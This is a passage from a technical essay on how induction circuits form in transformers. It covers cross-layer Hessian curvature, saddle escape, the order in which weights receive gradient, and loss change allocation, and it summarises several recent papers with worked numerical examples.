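| 0.8 | 0.119 | 0.4096 | 0.0192 | 0.448 | 0.3904 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

At 0.1, the diagonal entries are tiny and positive, so the loss looks nearly flat in all three layers when each weight is measured separately. But the curvature is −0.1995 along the escape direction, which training follows to leave the plateau. Almost all of that curvature comes from the off-diagonal entries, which are about 1,000 times as large in magnitude as the diagonal ones.

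The trace of the full Hessian is only 0.0003 at this point, so it doesn't reveal the escape direction either. A cross-layer estimate based on the Fisher matrix wouldn't reveal it, because every entry of the outer-product Hessian is 0.0001, on and off the diagonal. The negative curvature comes from the functional Hessian. Detecting this circuit before it forms therefore requires both the cross-layer blocks and the functional Hessian.

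Once the circuit has formed, the diagonal entries have all risen to 1, so, as with two weights, they show that a change happened but not where. The cross-layer entries are also 1, but this is weak evidence of a circuit. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) explains that the cross-layer part of the outer-product Hessian measures how similarly two parameter blocks change the model's output. Two redundant layers whose contributions add, with L = ½(1 − a − b)², also have a 1 in every entry. Their cross-layer entries are 1 from the start, whereas the circuit's begin negative.

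The circuit's cross-layer Hessian entries also pass through zero in the middle of the transition, when abc = ½. Shortly after this point, at a = b = c = 0.8, the Hessian looks almost diagonal.

The result also depends on how the weights are grouped. In an induction circuit, b and c belong to the same head. Treating them as one parameter block at 0.1 gives eigenvalues of −0.0997 and 0.0999. The later layer's smallest eigenvalue then captures half of the negative curvature, but it doesn't show that the earlier head is involved.

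### Leaving a saddle with no visible escape direction

When all three weights are zero, the whole Hessian is zero, including the cross-layer entries. Only the third derivative with respect to a, b and c together, which is −1, shows that the weights interact. The origin is therefore a degenerate saddle, where second derivatives may not identify a direction that lowers the loss. In the two-weight example, by contrast, the cross-layer entry is −1 at the origin.

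This difference affects how long the plateau lasts. Under gradient descent with very small steps, three equal weights w grow as dw/dt = w²(1 − w³). Growing from 0.1 to 0.5 takes about 8 units of time, and growing from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 98. With two weights, the same growth takes about 2 and 4 units.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same pattern holds for deep, fully connected networks with smooth activations and squared error. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the rest start at ordinary size. As ε shrinks, the time to escape

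- stays roughly constant if r = 1,
- grows as log(1/ε) if r = 2, and
- grows as 1/ε^(r−2) if r is 3 or more.

The total depth changes the time before the escape only by a constant factor, and a stronger correlation between input and target shortens it. The small layers grow at similar rates until the escape, so no single layer stands out.

The theorem assumes the target correlates linearly with the input, and it doesn't cover attention. It suggests why a circuit with several weak parts can take far longer to appear than one with two, but it doesn't predict how long a transformer's plateau lasts.

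### How the example differs from a transformer

By the time induction heads form, a transformer has already learned simpler patterns, such as how often each token occurs. These give every layer curvature of its own, which could easily hide a diagonal entry of 0.0001. The escape direction has the largest absolute curvature in the example, 0.1, but it may have one of the smallest in a real network.

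Single-layer measurements also detect more in a transformer than in the example. The softmax gives query and key weights a functional Hessian within their own blocks, which can be negative. Each layer adds directly to the residual stream, so one part of a circuit may reduce the loss slightly before the others exist. That part would then have its own gradient, which affects the order in which the parts are learned.

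### A plateau followed with the full Hessian

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, tracked the Hessian's extreme eigenvalues through a loss plateau in a transformer with four layers and about 600,000 parameters. The model saw a short string with K possible targets, followed by a selector that determined the right one. It first learned to ignore the selector and guess among the K targets, which kept the loss near log K for thousands of steps in most settings. The loss then dropped to almost zero.

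With 20 targets, the largest eigenvalue on the plateau was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005. The model was therefore near a saddle, with about 560 times less curvature along its escape direction than along its sharpest direction. At some other plateau checkpoints, the smallest eigenvalue was even closer to zero, so the ratio averaged about 12,000. During the transition, the largest eigenvalue rose sharply to between 30 and 80, depending on the setting. After training, the smallest eigenvalue was slightly positive.

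The sign of the smallest eigenvalue is more certain than its size. Power iteration is slow to separate this eigenvalue's shallow direction from the many directions with almost no curvature, and an unconverged estimate can only understate how negative the curvature is. In Sahasrabudhe's checks with 25 to 200 iterations, the estimate varied by less than 15% and the sign never changed.

On the plateau, successive weight changes pointed in almost random directions relative to each other, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04. This rose to about 0.8 at the transition. Even so, the model was making progress before the loss fell. About halfway through the plateau, shuffling the selectors between examples already made its predictions worse.

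To find the responsible heads, Sahasrabudhe set the output of each of the 16 heads to zero in turn:

| When the head was removed | Most important head, 20 targets | Second head, 20 targets | Most important head, 10 targets | Second head, 10 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transition | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| During the transition | 1.72 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| After the transition | 3.69 | 3.61 | 3.65 | 3.37 |

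The values are increases in loss, in nats. Zeroing the same first-layer head raised loss the most every time, but that head stood out clearly only during the transition with 20 targets. Afterwards, all four first-layer heads mattered about equally. The evidence for one critical head is therefore moderate. It also comes from a single random seed, and zeroing a head gives later layers inputs that did not occur in training.

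The eigenvalues show when the transition happened and the removals suggest where, but nothing connects the two. The missing link is the eigenvector v of the smallest eigenvalue λ, which we can split by head or layer:

λ = Σᵢⱼ vᵢᵀ Hᵢⱼ vⱼ.

In the three-weight example, with every weight at 0.1, the diagonal terms of this sum contribute 0.0001 and the cross-layer terms contribute −0.1996. The same split on Sahasrabudhe's model would show whether the escape direction involves the head that mattered most, and how much of the curvature along that direction comes from cross-layer terms.

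The direction along which training escapes a plateau can lie within a single layer. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied two-layer networks in which only the first layer trains. Gradient descent first learns the features that produce large gradients. The gradients then shrink, and if there is enough data, the Hessian develops negative eigenvalues whose eigenvectors point partly toward the features still to be learned. They proved this change in the Hessian, but used a heuristic argument and simulations to link it to later learning. A negative eigenvalue on a plateau is a plausible early sign of a transition, but it doesn't imply a circuit that spans layers.

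### Are cross-layer blocks small in real networks?

Many researchers describe a neural network's Hessian as nearly block-diagonal. The evidence for this in cross-layer blocks is mainly that they fade during training. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, observed this in a one-hidden-layer network with cross-entropy loss, where an initial striped pattern in the cross-layer block gradually disappeared. Zhang saw the same fading between distant layers of a four-layer network.

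Dong and colleagues offer only an initial analysis of the fading, since their proofs concern within-layer blocks at initialization. They dispute an older explanation of the block-diagonal structure, which attributes it to cross-entropy multiplying curvature by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct prediction. This factor vanishes as the model becomes confident, but they object that it multiplies diagonal and off-diagonal blocks alike, so it can't explain why the off-diagonal blocks would shrink relative to the diagonal ones.

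The functional Hessian is a better explanation because, in plain MLPs with piecewise-linear activations, it is nonzero only in the cross-layer blocks. It shrinks as the error shrinks.

Measurements on language models seem to disagree about how small the Hessian's off-diagonal blocks are. *CommuteProp* (2026) split the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 into blocks and found that the median cross-block entry was 7% as large as the median entry within a block. Granziol and Juarev found that a block-diagonal approximation had large errors in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. They multiplied the full Hessian by a random vector, repeated this with the vector set to zero outside one layer, and compared the two results within that layer. The length of the difference was 94% of the length of the full result.

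Both findings can be true because small entries add up. A length of 94% means that about 89% of the squared length came from outside the layer. If the other 27 layers contributed equally, a typical cross-layer block would be about half as large as a layer's own block. The median is also barely affected by the few large entries that dominate such a sum.

The second model that Granziol and Juarev tested, a code model with 1.3 billion parameters, provides weaker evidence. The difference between the two results was 121% as long as the full result, and the two results pointed in unrelated directions. If other layers dominated, the difference would be close to 100%. Numerical noise in both results would better explain the higher value.

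Other measurements show which layers interact. In an early example, *Gathering and Exploiting Higher-Order Information when Training Large Structured Models* (Wolinski, 2023) reduced the Hessians of two convolutional image models to one number per pair of weight groups, uᵢᵀHᵢⱼuⱼ, where u is the gradient. In the smaller model, all layers except the first interacted at initialization. Wolinski calls the block-diagonal approximation of the Hessian "very rough", though it was more reasonable for the inverse Hessian, which many optimizers use.

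*Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) maps an approximate Hessian of OPT-125M and finds stronger correlations between layers in the early and middle parts of the model than in the last part. The map is a Fisher approximation, so it leaves out the functional Hessian. A second experiment reduced the numerical precision of two weight matrices at a time. Some of the largest losses in prediction quality came from pairs that included a value matrix and from pairs that combined the two MLP matrices. A large loss for a pair doesn't prove that the two matrices interact, because one of them may have caused most of it.

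Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, found that in plain MLPs with 8 to 12 layers, the size of the Hessian block linking two layers fell roughly exponentially with the number of layers between them. It fell much more slowly in MLPs with residual connections, which transformers also have. The two kinds of network also differed in normalization, so residual connections may not be the only cause.

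In a tiny attention model, they found that the outer-product Hessian made up less than 2% of the size of the block between queries and keys. But their blocks contain derivatives with respect to the layers' outputs, not the layers' weights. In the three-weight example, such derivatives would show no negative curvature, so this method could miss a forming circuit.

The best argument for treating layers separately comes from optimization. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 150 million parameters, using the outer-product Hessian to choose each step. Training reached the target loss in 54 steps with the full matrix and 78 without the cross-layer blocks, while SOAP, a strong existing optimizer, took 292. Leaving out the cross-layer blocks therefore slowed training relatively little.

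The comparison provides little evidence about detecting circuits, because both versions leave out the functional Hessian, which contains nearly all the cross-layer curvature in the example at a = b = c = 0.1. The comparison also began after about 150 million tokens of ordinary training, when induction heads may already have formed. The layerwise version needed smaller steps to stay stable. This may be because, as in the example near a = b = c = 1, each weight's update is large enough to correct the whole error alone, so the three updates together make about three times the needed correction.

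### Measuring the interaction between two heads

The cross-layer block between two heads describes how the gradient of one head changes when the weights of the other move. We can measure it with a Hessian-vector product that starts at one head and is read out at another:

1. Choose a vector v that is nonzero only in the weights of a suspected previous-token head.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at θ + εv and at θ − εv on the same batch, where ε is a small step.
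3. Subtract the second gradient from the first and divide by 2ε, which gives approximately Hv.
4. Read out the entries of Hv that belong to a suspected induction head.

Granziol and Juarev use this finite-difference method for whole models. It takes two gradient computations and no second derivatives, so it should also work with fast attention code. Numerical precision is the main risk. They give typical errors of about 0.00001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.01 in the 16-bit format common in training. An error of 0.01 would be twice the size of the smallest eigenvalue in Sahasrabudhe's model.

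One product gives the readout at every other head, so the number of products grows with the number of starting heads, not the number of pairs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a full map with ten random vectors per head takes 1,440 products, or 2,880 gradient computations, at each checkpoint. The average squared length of the readout then estimates the squared size of each cross-layer block.

Random vectors spread the measurement over all of a head's weights, about 197,000 in GPT-2 small, so they may miss a single escape direction. A more targeted choice is uᵢ, the change in head i's weights from before the transition to after it. At a checkpoint on the plateau, uᵢᵀHᵢⱼuⱼ is negative if moving both heads lowers the loss by more than their separate effects predict. Computing it for all pairs takes 144 Hessian-vector products, one per head. However, uᵢ is known only after the transition. The movement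 between neighboring checkpoints on the plateau is available earlier, but it may be mostly noise, as in Sahasrabudhe's model.

The size of a cross-layer block also depends on the scale of the weights. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh correct for scale by dividing the block's size by the geometric mean of the sizes of the two diagonal blocks, and the same correction works for weights. The outer-product Hessian alone can't produce a ratio above 1, so a higher ratio indicates that the functional Hessian contributes. In the example, the ratio falls from 998 when both weights are 0.1 to 1 at the end of training. In a transformer, curvature from everything else the two heads do would make the ratio much smaller.

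For larger movements, we can measure the interaction directly from four values of the loss:

L(θ + uᵢ + uⱼ) − L(θ + uᵢ) − L(θ + uⱼ) + L(θ).

This needs only forward passes, and it corrects the problem with the reduced-precision experiment by subtracting the separate effects. Starting from 0.1 in the example, raising a or b alone to 1 lowers the loss by 0.009, and raising both lowers it by 0.094. Raising all three weights lowers it by 0.499, so even the right pair produces less than a fifth of the whole circuit's reduction in loss.

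## In what order do the weights of an induction circuit receive a gradient?

Gradient descent from small weights builds an induction circuit roughly backwards. The second layer's output matrix gets a useful gradient first, then its query-key weights, and last the first layer's previous-token head. This order follows from the chain rule and the uniform attention of an untrained head. The order matters for localization because the matrix that changes most when the loss drops may be the last one to receive a useful gradient.

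### Why uniform attention sets an order

In the three-weight example, the output was abc. The gradient of each weight contained the other two, so at the origin none of them could move. A real attention head isn't stuck in this way. When its query and key weights are zero, the softmax gives every token the same share of attention, ε, and the head passes on an average of the context. Near the start, a better approximation of the circuit is

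output = cε(1 + εb(1 + a)).

As before, a stands for the previous-token head, b for the match between query and key, and c for copying. With b = 0, the induction head gives the right token a share ε and copies it with strength c. Raising b increases that share in proportion to what the earlier head has passed on, which is ε(1 + a), because even an untrained head passes on a little of the preceding token. The derivatives of the output are:

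- for c: ε + ε²b(1 + a)
- for b: ε²c(1 + a)
- for a: ε²bc

At the origin only c has a gradient. b gets one once c has grown, and a gets one only after both b and c have grown. The table shows gradient descent with very small steps on the loss ½(1 − output)², for ε = 0.01. I hold c at 1 once it reaches that value, because in a real context the average also contains wrong tokens, which stop the output matrix from growing much further.

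| Time | c | b | a | Downhill pull on b | Downhill pull on a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.00010 | 0.0000005 | 0.0100 |
| 4,900 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.00011 | 0.00005 | 0.0101 |
| 9,800 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.00015 | 0.00011 | 0.0102 |

"Which weight comes first?" can refer to when each weight first receives a gradient, when it does most of its moving, or when behaviour changes. The gradient reaches c first, then b, then a. Weight c finishes moving by time 100, while a and b are still accelerating at time 9,800. Behaviour has hardly changed by the end of the table, although all three weights have reached ½. The loss falls only when the logits grow large enough for the softmax to concentrate, at which point the approximation breaks down.

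The Hessian shows the same order. The entry that pairs b with c, which measures how a small change in c alters the gradient of b, is −ε² at the origin. The cross-layer entry, which pairs a with b, is zero there and becomes about −ε² only after c has reached 1. The negative cross-layer curvature of a forming circuit may therefore be absent at initialization, so a search for it should include later checkpoints on the plateau.

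### Three gradient steps in a small transformer

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) works this out for an actual two-layer model. In its sequences, characters mostly follow one another as often as they do in Shakespeare's text, except after a few trigger characters. Each trigger is always followed by the same output character within a sequence, but that character changes between sequences, so a model has to look it up in the context. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted these outputs with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

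Bietti and colleagues simplified the model to make the roles of the matrices clear. They froze the embeddings, both value matrices and the first layer's output matrix at random values, and replaced the query matrices with the identity. In the attention layers, they trained only the second layer's output matrix and the two key matrices.

They treat each of these as an associative memory, a matrix of the form W = Σᵢ vᵢuᵢᵀ that stores pairs of vectors. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so multiplying W by uᵢ gives vᵢ plus a little noise. Gradient descent produces such matrices because the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of errors times inputs.

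Starting from zero, one gradient step per matrix is enough to store the right pairs, if the steps come in this order:

1. **Second-layer output matrix.** Both heads still average over the context. The right answer always occurs somewhere in that context, while any other character is no more common than usual. Averaged over many sequences with the answer k, the input to the matrix therefore leans toward k. The step stores the pair "attended k, predict k" for every character, with strength η/(NT), where η is the learning rate, N the vocabulary size and T the sequence length. Predictions stay close to random, because all the other characters in the context get the same support.
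2. **Second-layer key matrix.** At each position, the gradient multiplies two things: how much the character there already supports the right answer, and how its key differs from the average key. The support is zero until the output matrix has learned. After that, it picks out the output character, whose key contains a faint trace of the trigger just before it. The step stores the pair "key that contains k, query k".
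3. **First-layer key matrix.** This gradient contains the same support, multiplied by the match between the query and what the first head has passed on. The match is zero until the second-layer key matrix has learned. The step stores the pair "position t attends to position t − 1".

The trace of the trigger in the key comes from causal masking. A head that averages over the first t positions gives each a share of 1/t. The trigger's share is therefore larger at the output character, which directly follows the trigger, than at any later position before the trigger recurs. This small difference produces a signal of only order 1/T in the key matrix.

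The proof assumes unlimited data, a vocabulary that is large compared with the context, and a single trigger. It also fixes the order of the steps, so it shows that this order works. The reverse order cannot start from zero because the gradients contain factors that are zero there.

### Probes and delayed training

Bietti and colleagues also tested the order in ordinary training, with stochastic gradient descent on batches of 512 sequences. They measured each matrix's recall as the share of its intended pairs for which the correct partner gets the highest value. Then they froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps.

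The key matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen. The output matrix did learn its pairs with both key matrices frozen, though accuracy stayed poor. The order of the two key matrices was less strict. The second-layer key matrix was easier to learn with the first-layer one frozen than the other way round, but training both together seemed to help. In the first-layer key matrix, the pairs for early positions formed much faster than those for late ones, probably because attending to a trigger's first appearance is enough.

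Because this result comes from an intervention, it is good evidence that the key matrices depend on the output matrix. Recall scores can also detect learning before it has much effect on behaviour. When all the matrices trained together, along with a feed-forward layer, the output matrix's recall rose early, while predictions from context improved only mildly and the full mechanism took longer to develop. However, recall is an imperfect measure of training progress, because the scores of the output matrix and the feed-forward layer fell slightly later in training as the two began to compete, even though the model was not getting worse at the task.

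The training data affected which matrix was the bottleneck in learning the circuit. Having fewer triggers, or rare ones, appeared to delay learning in the output matrix, while triggers that varied between sequences appeared to delay it in the key matrices.

### Nineteen numbers, of which three form the circuit

Considering one matrix at a time does not show what happens when all of them train at once. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) answers this for a two-layer model that receives N item-label pairs and must then output the label of one of the items. The model has one head per layer, merged query-key matrices and no MLPs. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it.

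This model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of an item's vector. Muşat and colleagues prove that training moves the weights along only 19 directions, whose coordinates they call pseudo-parameters. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that gradients are averaged over the whole data distribution, and that any rotation of the items, labels or positions leaves this distribution unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the average gradient has no preferred direction within a block of weights. It can only raise or lower a multiple of the identity, or of one fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's. The first layer has 3 such multiples, the second has 12 and the output layer has 4.

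In training, 3 of the 19 directions grew much larger than the rest, one in each layer. They are the counterparts of a, b and c. When Muşat and colleagues repeated the training with only these 3 free to change, the induction head still formed, along a very similar path and slightly faster. The transition therefore requires all 3 of these directions and none of the other 16. Because the 3 lie in different matrices, even the simplest complete description of the transition does not place it in a single location.

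For the model with 3 free parameters, they also prove how long emergence takes. They count a parameter as having emerged when it passes ½:

| Parameter | Counterpart above | Time to emerge |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer copies the retrieved label | c | proportional to N |
| Second layer matches the query with a retrieved item | b | proportional to N² |
| First layer attends from a label to its item | a | proportional to N² |

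The output parameter always comes first and the first-layer parameter last. Doubling the number of pairs should make the induction head take about four times as long to form, and the paper's simulations agreed with this in the limit of long contexts. The simple approximation above gives the same scaling, with ε in place of 1/N, and in it the parameter a also passes ½ after b does.

These times describe when the weights emerge, and the loss falls sharply only after the weights grow beyond the threshold that defines emergence. A logit of ½ multiplies a token's share of attention by only about 1.65, far less than a head needs to concentrate on its target. According to Muşat and colleagues, the first-layer parameter gets a very strong gradient once the other two have emerged, so it changes quickly at the end. A layer-by-layer measurement taken as the loss drops could therefore easily single out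 the first layer.

The quadratic law seems to contradict the formula of Aoyama and colleagues for real language models, in which longer sequences mean fewer updates before induction heads appear. But in the theory, the model makes one scored prediction per sequence and a longer context adds only distractors, while in ordinary text it adds more predictions and more repeated words. I would therefore not use the quadratic law to predict when induction heads form in a language model.

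Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, earlier used three parameters that set the attention scores directly to describe how an induction head forms. Muşat and colleagues match each one to one of their own three parameters. They then derive from gradient descent what Reddy's model assumed.

### A theory in which the first layer learns first

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) prove in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that a two-layer model can learn an induction head in the opposite order, the first layer before the second. Each token in their sequences depends on one earlier token, its parent, whose position is the same in every sequence. If every token's parent is the token just before it, the learned solution is an induction head.

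The proof fixes the output weights at their correct values and starts the second layer's matching matrix at β₀ times the identity, where β₀ is small but nonzero. Training then updates only the first layer, followed by only the second. The first layer's gradient is proportional to β₀ and grows with the statistical dependence between two positions. It is therefore largest for the attention from a token to its parent, the position that best predicts it.

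This result fits the same rule as the others. The first layer can learn because the output weights and the match are already in place, if only weakly. In the approximation above, with c = 1 and b = β₀, the derivatives are ε²β₀ for a and ε² for b, so b would move faster if both were free to change. The first layer gets ahead because of the two-stage schedule.

The example also shows that weights can change long before behaviour does. The previous-token head in the first layer is essentially complete by the end of the first stage, but the loss doesn't fall substantially until the second stage, when the first layer is no longer changing. Someone who dated the transition by the loss would therefore find change only in the second layer.

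### Why feed-forward weights learn before attention

Induction heads compete with simpler ways of predicting the next token, which usually get a stronger gradient. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, added noise to the trigger task. The trigger is followed by either the correct output for that sequence or, with probability α, a generic token that is the same in all sequences, similar to "the" after "to" or "in". A model can predict the generic token from the current token alone, but it needs the context to predict the correct output.

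Their analysis takes one gradient step from zero in a model with a linear feed-forward layer and one attention layer. The step produces the following advantages for the generic token over all others, with η_f and η_v as the learning rates of the feed-forward and value matrices:

| Weights | Advantage after one step | Examples needed for a reliable signal |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | about η_f · α | a constant number, up to logarithms |
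| Value | about η_v · α / N | about N |
| Query and key | none, since the gradient is zero | does not apply |

With equal learning rates and the 65 characters used in the experiments, the feed-forward layer's signal is 65 times as strong as the value matrix's. The feed-forward layer receives only the last token, which is always the trigger, so every example pushes its weights in the same direction. The value matrix receives an average of the whole context, in which any one token has a small share and the rest is noise.

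The query and key weights learn after the feed-forward and value matrices. Once those matrices are in place, a single gradient step of ordinary size makes attention prefer positions just after the trigger, by a logit margin of at least order 1/N³. Among those positions, attention also prefers correct outputs to generic ones, by a smaller margin of at least order 1/N⁴. These margins show the direction in which attention starts to move, but not how long it takes to learn.

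In a full two-layer transformer trained on this task with α = 0.5, the model learned the generic token in very few steps and the induction head more slowly. When Chen and colleagues removed the second layer's MLP after training, the model gave the correct output a probability of about 0.98, so the two kinds of prediction depended on different parts of the network.

Pythia-1B, a public language model with many saved checkpoints, shows a similar sequence. Chen and colleagues gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". From about step 10 to step 1,000, the model answered "the". The probability of the correct name began to rise after step 500, and the model preferred it from about step 2,000. Pythia trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. With these settings, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads form near step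 390. This estimate is compatible with the timeline, but the task also requires several other heads, so the model's answers can't establish when the induction heads formed.

An early, simple solution doesn't only precede the induction circuit. It can also reduce the circuit's gradient, because examples that the model already predicts well no longer contribute to it. In their 2026 paper, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derive the size of this effect. If the model has fully memorized the common associations and the vocabulary is large, the gradient of the induction circuit shrinks by the factor

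r + (1 − r)v,

where r is the frequency of rare tokens, which the model can't memorize, and v is how often a common token has an unusual partner. With r = v = 0.1, the factor is 0.19, so the circuit gets about a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise have. Repetition works in the other direction. In long contexts, the gradient is proportional to the number of times the relevant pair occurs.

A weak gradient in the future induction head can mean that an earlier matrix hasn't been learned yet, or that another mechanism already solves most of the examples. Measuring the gradient on text with rare, repeated pairs would distinguish these cases, because memorized associations don't help on such text.

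### Several heads, three layers and several phases

All these derivations use one or two attention layers with a single head each, where each matrix can serve only one function. Bietti and colleagues caution that with more heads and layers, it is harder to predict which weights will learn an association, and that the same mechanism can form in different heads in different runs.

A third layer is enough to create a contest. Musat and colleagues trained a model with three layers of one head each. The circuit can then use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. They varied the initial strength of two matches, the one through which layer 2 reads from layer 1 and the one through which layer 3 reads from layer 2, and recorded which circuit won:

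- The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own match started out strong.
- The circuit in layers 1 and 3 did better when the match between layers 1 and 2 started out strong, although it does not use that match.
- The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a strong start for both matches, including the one it does not use.

Their tentative explanation is that the circuits in layers 1–2 and 1–3 share a previous-token head and support each other, while the circuit in layers 2–3 uses the middle layer for a different function. If the circuit in layers 2–3 starts out strong, it holds back the one in layers 1–3, which can allow the one in layers 1–2 to form instead. Wherever the circuit in layers 2–3 competed with another, the boundary between the two outcomes was sharp, so a small difference in the initial weights can move the transition to other layers. Early gradients in a layer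 therefore don't guarantee that the circuit will form there, since they may belong to one that loses the competition.

Other tasks have more than one transition. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention models to infer from four examples which of three labelling rules applies, and then to label a new item that isn't among the examples. Accuracy rose in three jumps, and each jump brought a different attention pattern:

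| Accuracy | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | the query attends to itself | the query attends to itself |
| about 75% | the query attends to the labels | the query attends to itself |
| 100% | each label attends to its item | the query attends to the labels |

Layer 1 changes its role at both later jumps, and layer 2 only at the last one. If the order were backward, layer 2 would change first, but the table doesn't show this. This doesn't refute the gradient argument, because attention patterns don't show when the value and output weights were learned. The table does show that a layer can take part in several transitions and lose what it learned in an earlier one. A layer's total change over training would combine the changes from all of these transitions.

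When Minegishi and colleagues gave the model several heads per layer, different heads specialized in parallel and the jumps in accuracy became much less visible. The attention measures of individual heads still changed abruptly, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that no circuit is forming.

### When all weights of a language model train together

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analysed a setting closer to real training, in which all the weights start small and train at the same time on natural text. Their model has any number of attention layers and a shared output matrix. For the first s steps with learning rate η, the weights grow approximately as follows:

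| Weights | Growth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output | sη | the gradient is there from the start |
| Value | (sη)²/2 | the gradient is proportional to the output weights |
| Query and key | (sη)⁴/8 | the gradient is proportional to the output weights times the value weights |

The exponents follow from adding up the gradients. The output weights grow in proportion to s, so the value weights grow as the sum of s, which is s²/2. The gradient of the query and key weights is proportional to s · s²/2, which sums to s⁴/8. At sη = 0.02, the three factors are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002. Each factor multiplies a fixed matrix of word statistics, such as how often one word follows another.

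This agrees with the other theories that the output side learns first. But it gives no order between layers, since every layer has the same leading term, probably because these terms describe what each layer can learn by itself from the tokens in the residual stream. An induction circuit depends on one layer reading another's output, which is a smaller effect at this stage. The backward order of Bietti and colleagues would then appear only in the corrections to the leading terms, and measurements of whole layers would mostly show the shared word statistics.

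In a three-layer attention model trained on simple stories, the learned and predicted weights had cosine similarities above 0.998 when the learning rate was small. With a learning rate ten times as high, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

Im and colleagues then compared the predictions with checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, MLPs and many heads. Early in training, the attention weights agreed strongly with the predicted word associations in every layer except the first. Layers differed more as training went on:

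- Earlier layers drifted away from the associations first.
- Heads in layer 2 took longer to align with them than heads in layers 13 and 24.
- Heads in layer 13 became different from one another sooner than heads in the other two layers.

The theory's equal treatment of all layers is therefore only a starting point. But these speeds do not establish the order in which layers receive a gradient. They are based on each layer's similarity to a fixed pattern of word associations, which a layer can lose for many reasons besides forming an induction circuit. Im and colleagues examined individual heads in only three layers and did not link them to induction.

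### Measuring the order in an ordinary run

When the weights start at random values, every matrix has a nonzero gradient from the first step, so the order is hard to tell from gradient norms. The part of the gradient that points toward the circuit appears later. Bietti and colleagues expect random starts to behave like zero starts when the vectors have many dimensions, because random weights are then almost perpendicular to the pairs that the circuit needs.

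We can measure this useful part by projecting a matrix's gradient onto the pairs it should store. For a first-layer key matrix with learned position vectors pₜ, the projection is Σₜ pₜ₋₁ᵀ G pₜ, where G is the gradient with respect to the merged query-key matrix. Models with rotary embeddings have no such position vectors, so we can instead project onto the difference between a head's weights before and after the transition, though only after the transition has happened. The norm of each matrix's change between checkpoints gives the order in which the matrices move, and the advantage on late tokens that Olsson and colleagues measured shows when behaviour changes. Recording all three in the same run would show whether a peak in one layer marks the beginning or the end of the circuit's formation.

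The optimizer can shorten the delays between these stages. Most of the theories above assume plain gradient descent, where a gradient 100 times smaller moves the weights 100 times more slowly. Adam largely compensates for small gradients, so a small but steady gradient can move a matrix almost as fast as a large one. If sampling noise dominates the gradient, as it often does for single heads, much of the delay remains. Adam also can't create a direction that is missing from the gradient, so a first-layer key matrix still gets no useful direction until the output matrix and the match above it have developed.

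## How much of the fall in loss can be credited to each layer or head?

Loss change allocation (LCA) divides every change in the loss among the parameters, so each layer or head gets a share in the same unit as the loss. These shares depend on the order in which the weights moved, so a head that forms early can receive almost nothing for a later drop it made possible. No published study appears to have tracked the shares of individual attention heads as induction heads form.

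### Gradient times movement

The method, which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *LCA*, starts from the fundamental theorem of calculus. If training moves the weights from θ₀ to θ_T along a path C, then

L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = ∫_C ∇L(θ) · dθ.

The dot product is a sum over parameters, so the integral splits into one integral per parameter. For a very short step, parameter i contributes

Aᵢ = (∂L/∂θᵢ) · Δθᵢ,

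its gradient times its movement. Aᵢ is negative if the parameter lowered the loss. I use "credit" for the fall in loss, −Aᵢ, so that positive credit means the parameter helped. A parameter gets no credit if it stays still or if it moves where the loss is flat. Adding up the credits of a head's parameters gives the credit of the head.

Credit avoids the scaling problem that affects curvature. If a query matrix is scaled up by 10, its gradient is 10 times smaller, but the matrix must move 10 times as far for the same effect, so the two changes cancel. The optimizer may still take a different path when it starts from the rescaled weights.

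Real training steps are too long for the simple product to be accurate. Suppose the loss is L = ½w² and a step takes w from 1 to −0.9. The gradient at the start is 1 and the movement is −1.9, which gives a credit of 1.9. The loss falls by only 0.095, because the gradient changes sign on the way. Lan and colleagues found that the simple product overestimated the fall in loss in every network they tested. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained with SGD, the overestimate was about 1,190%.

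They corrected this with Simpson's rule, which uses the gradient at the start, middle and end of each step:

(g_start + 4 g_middle + g_end) / 6.

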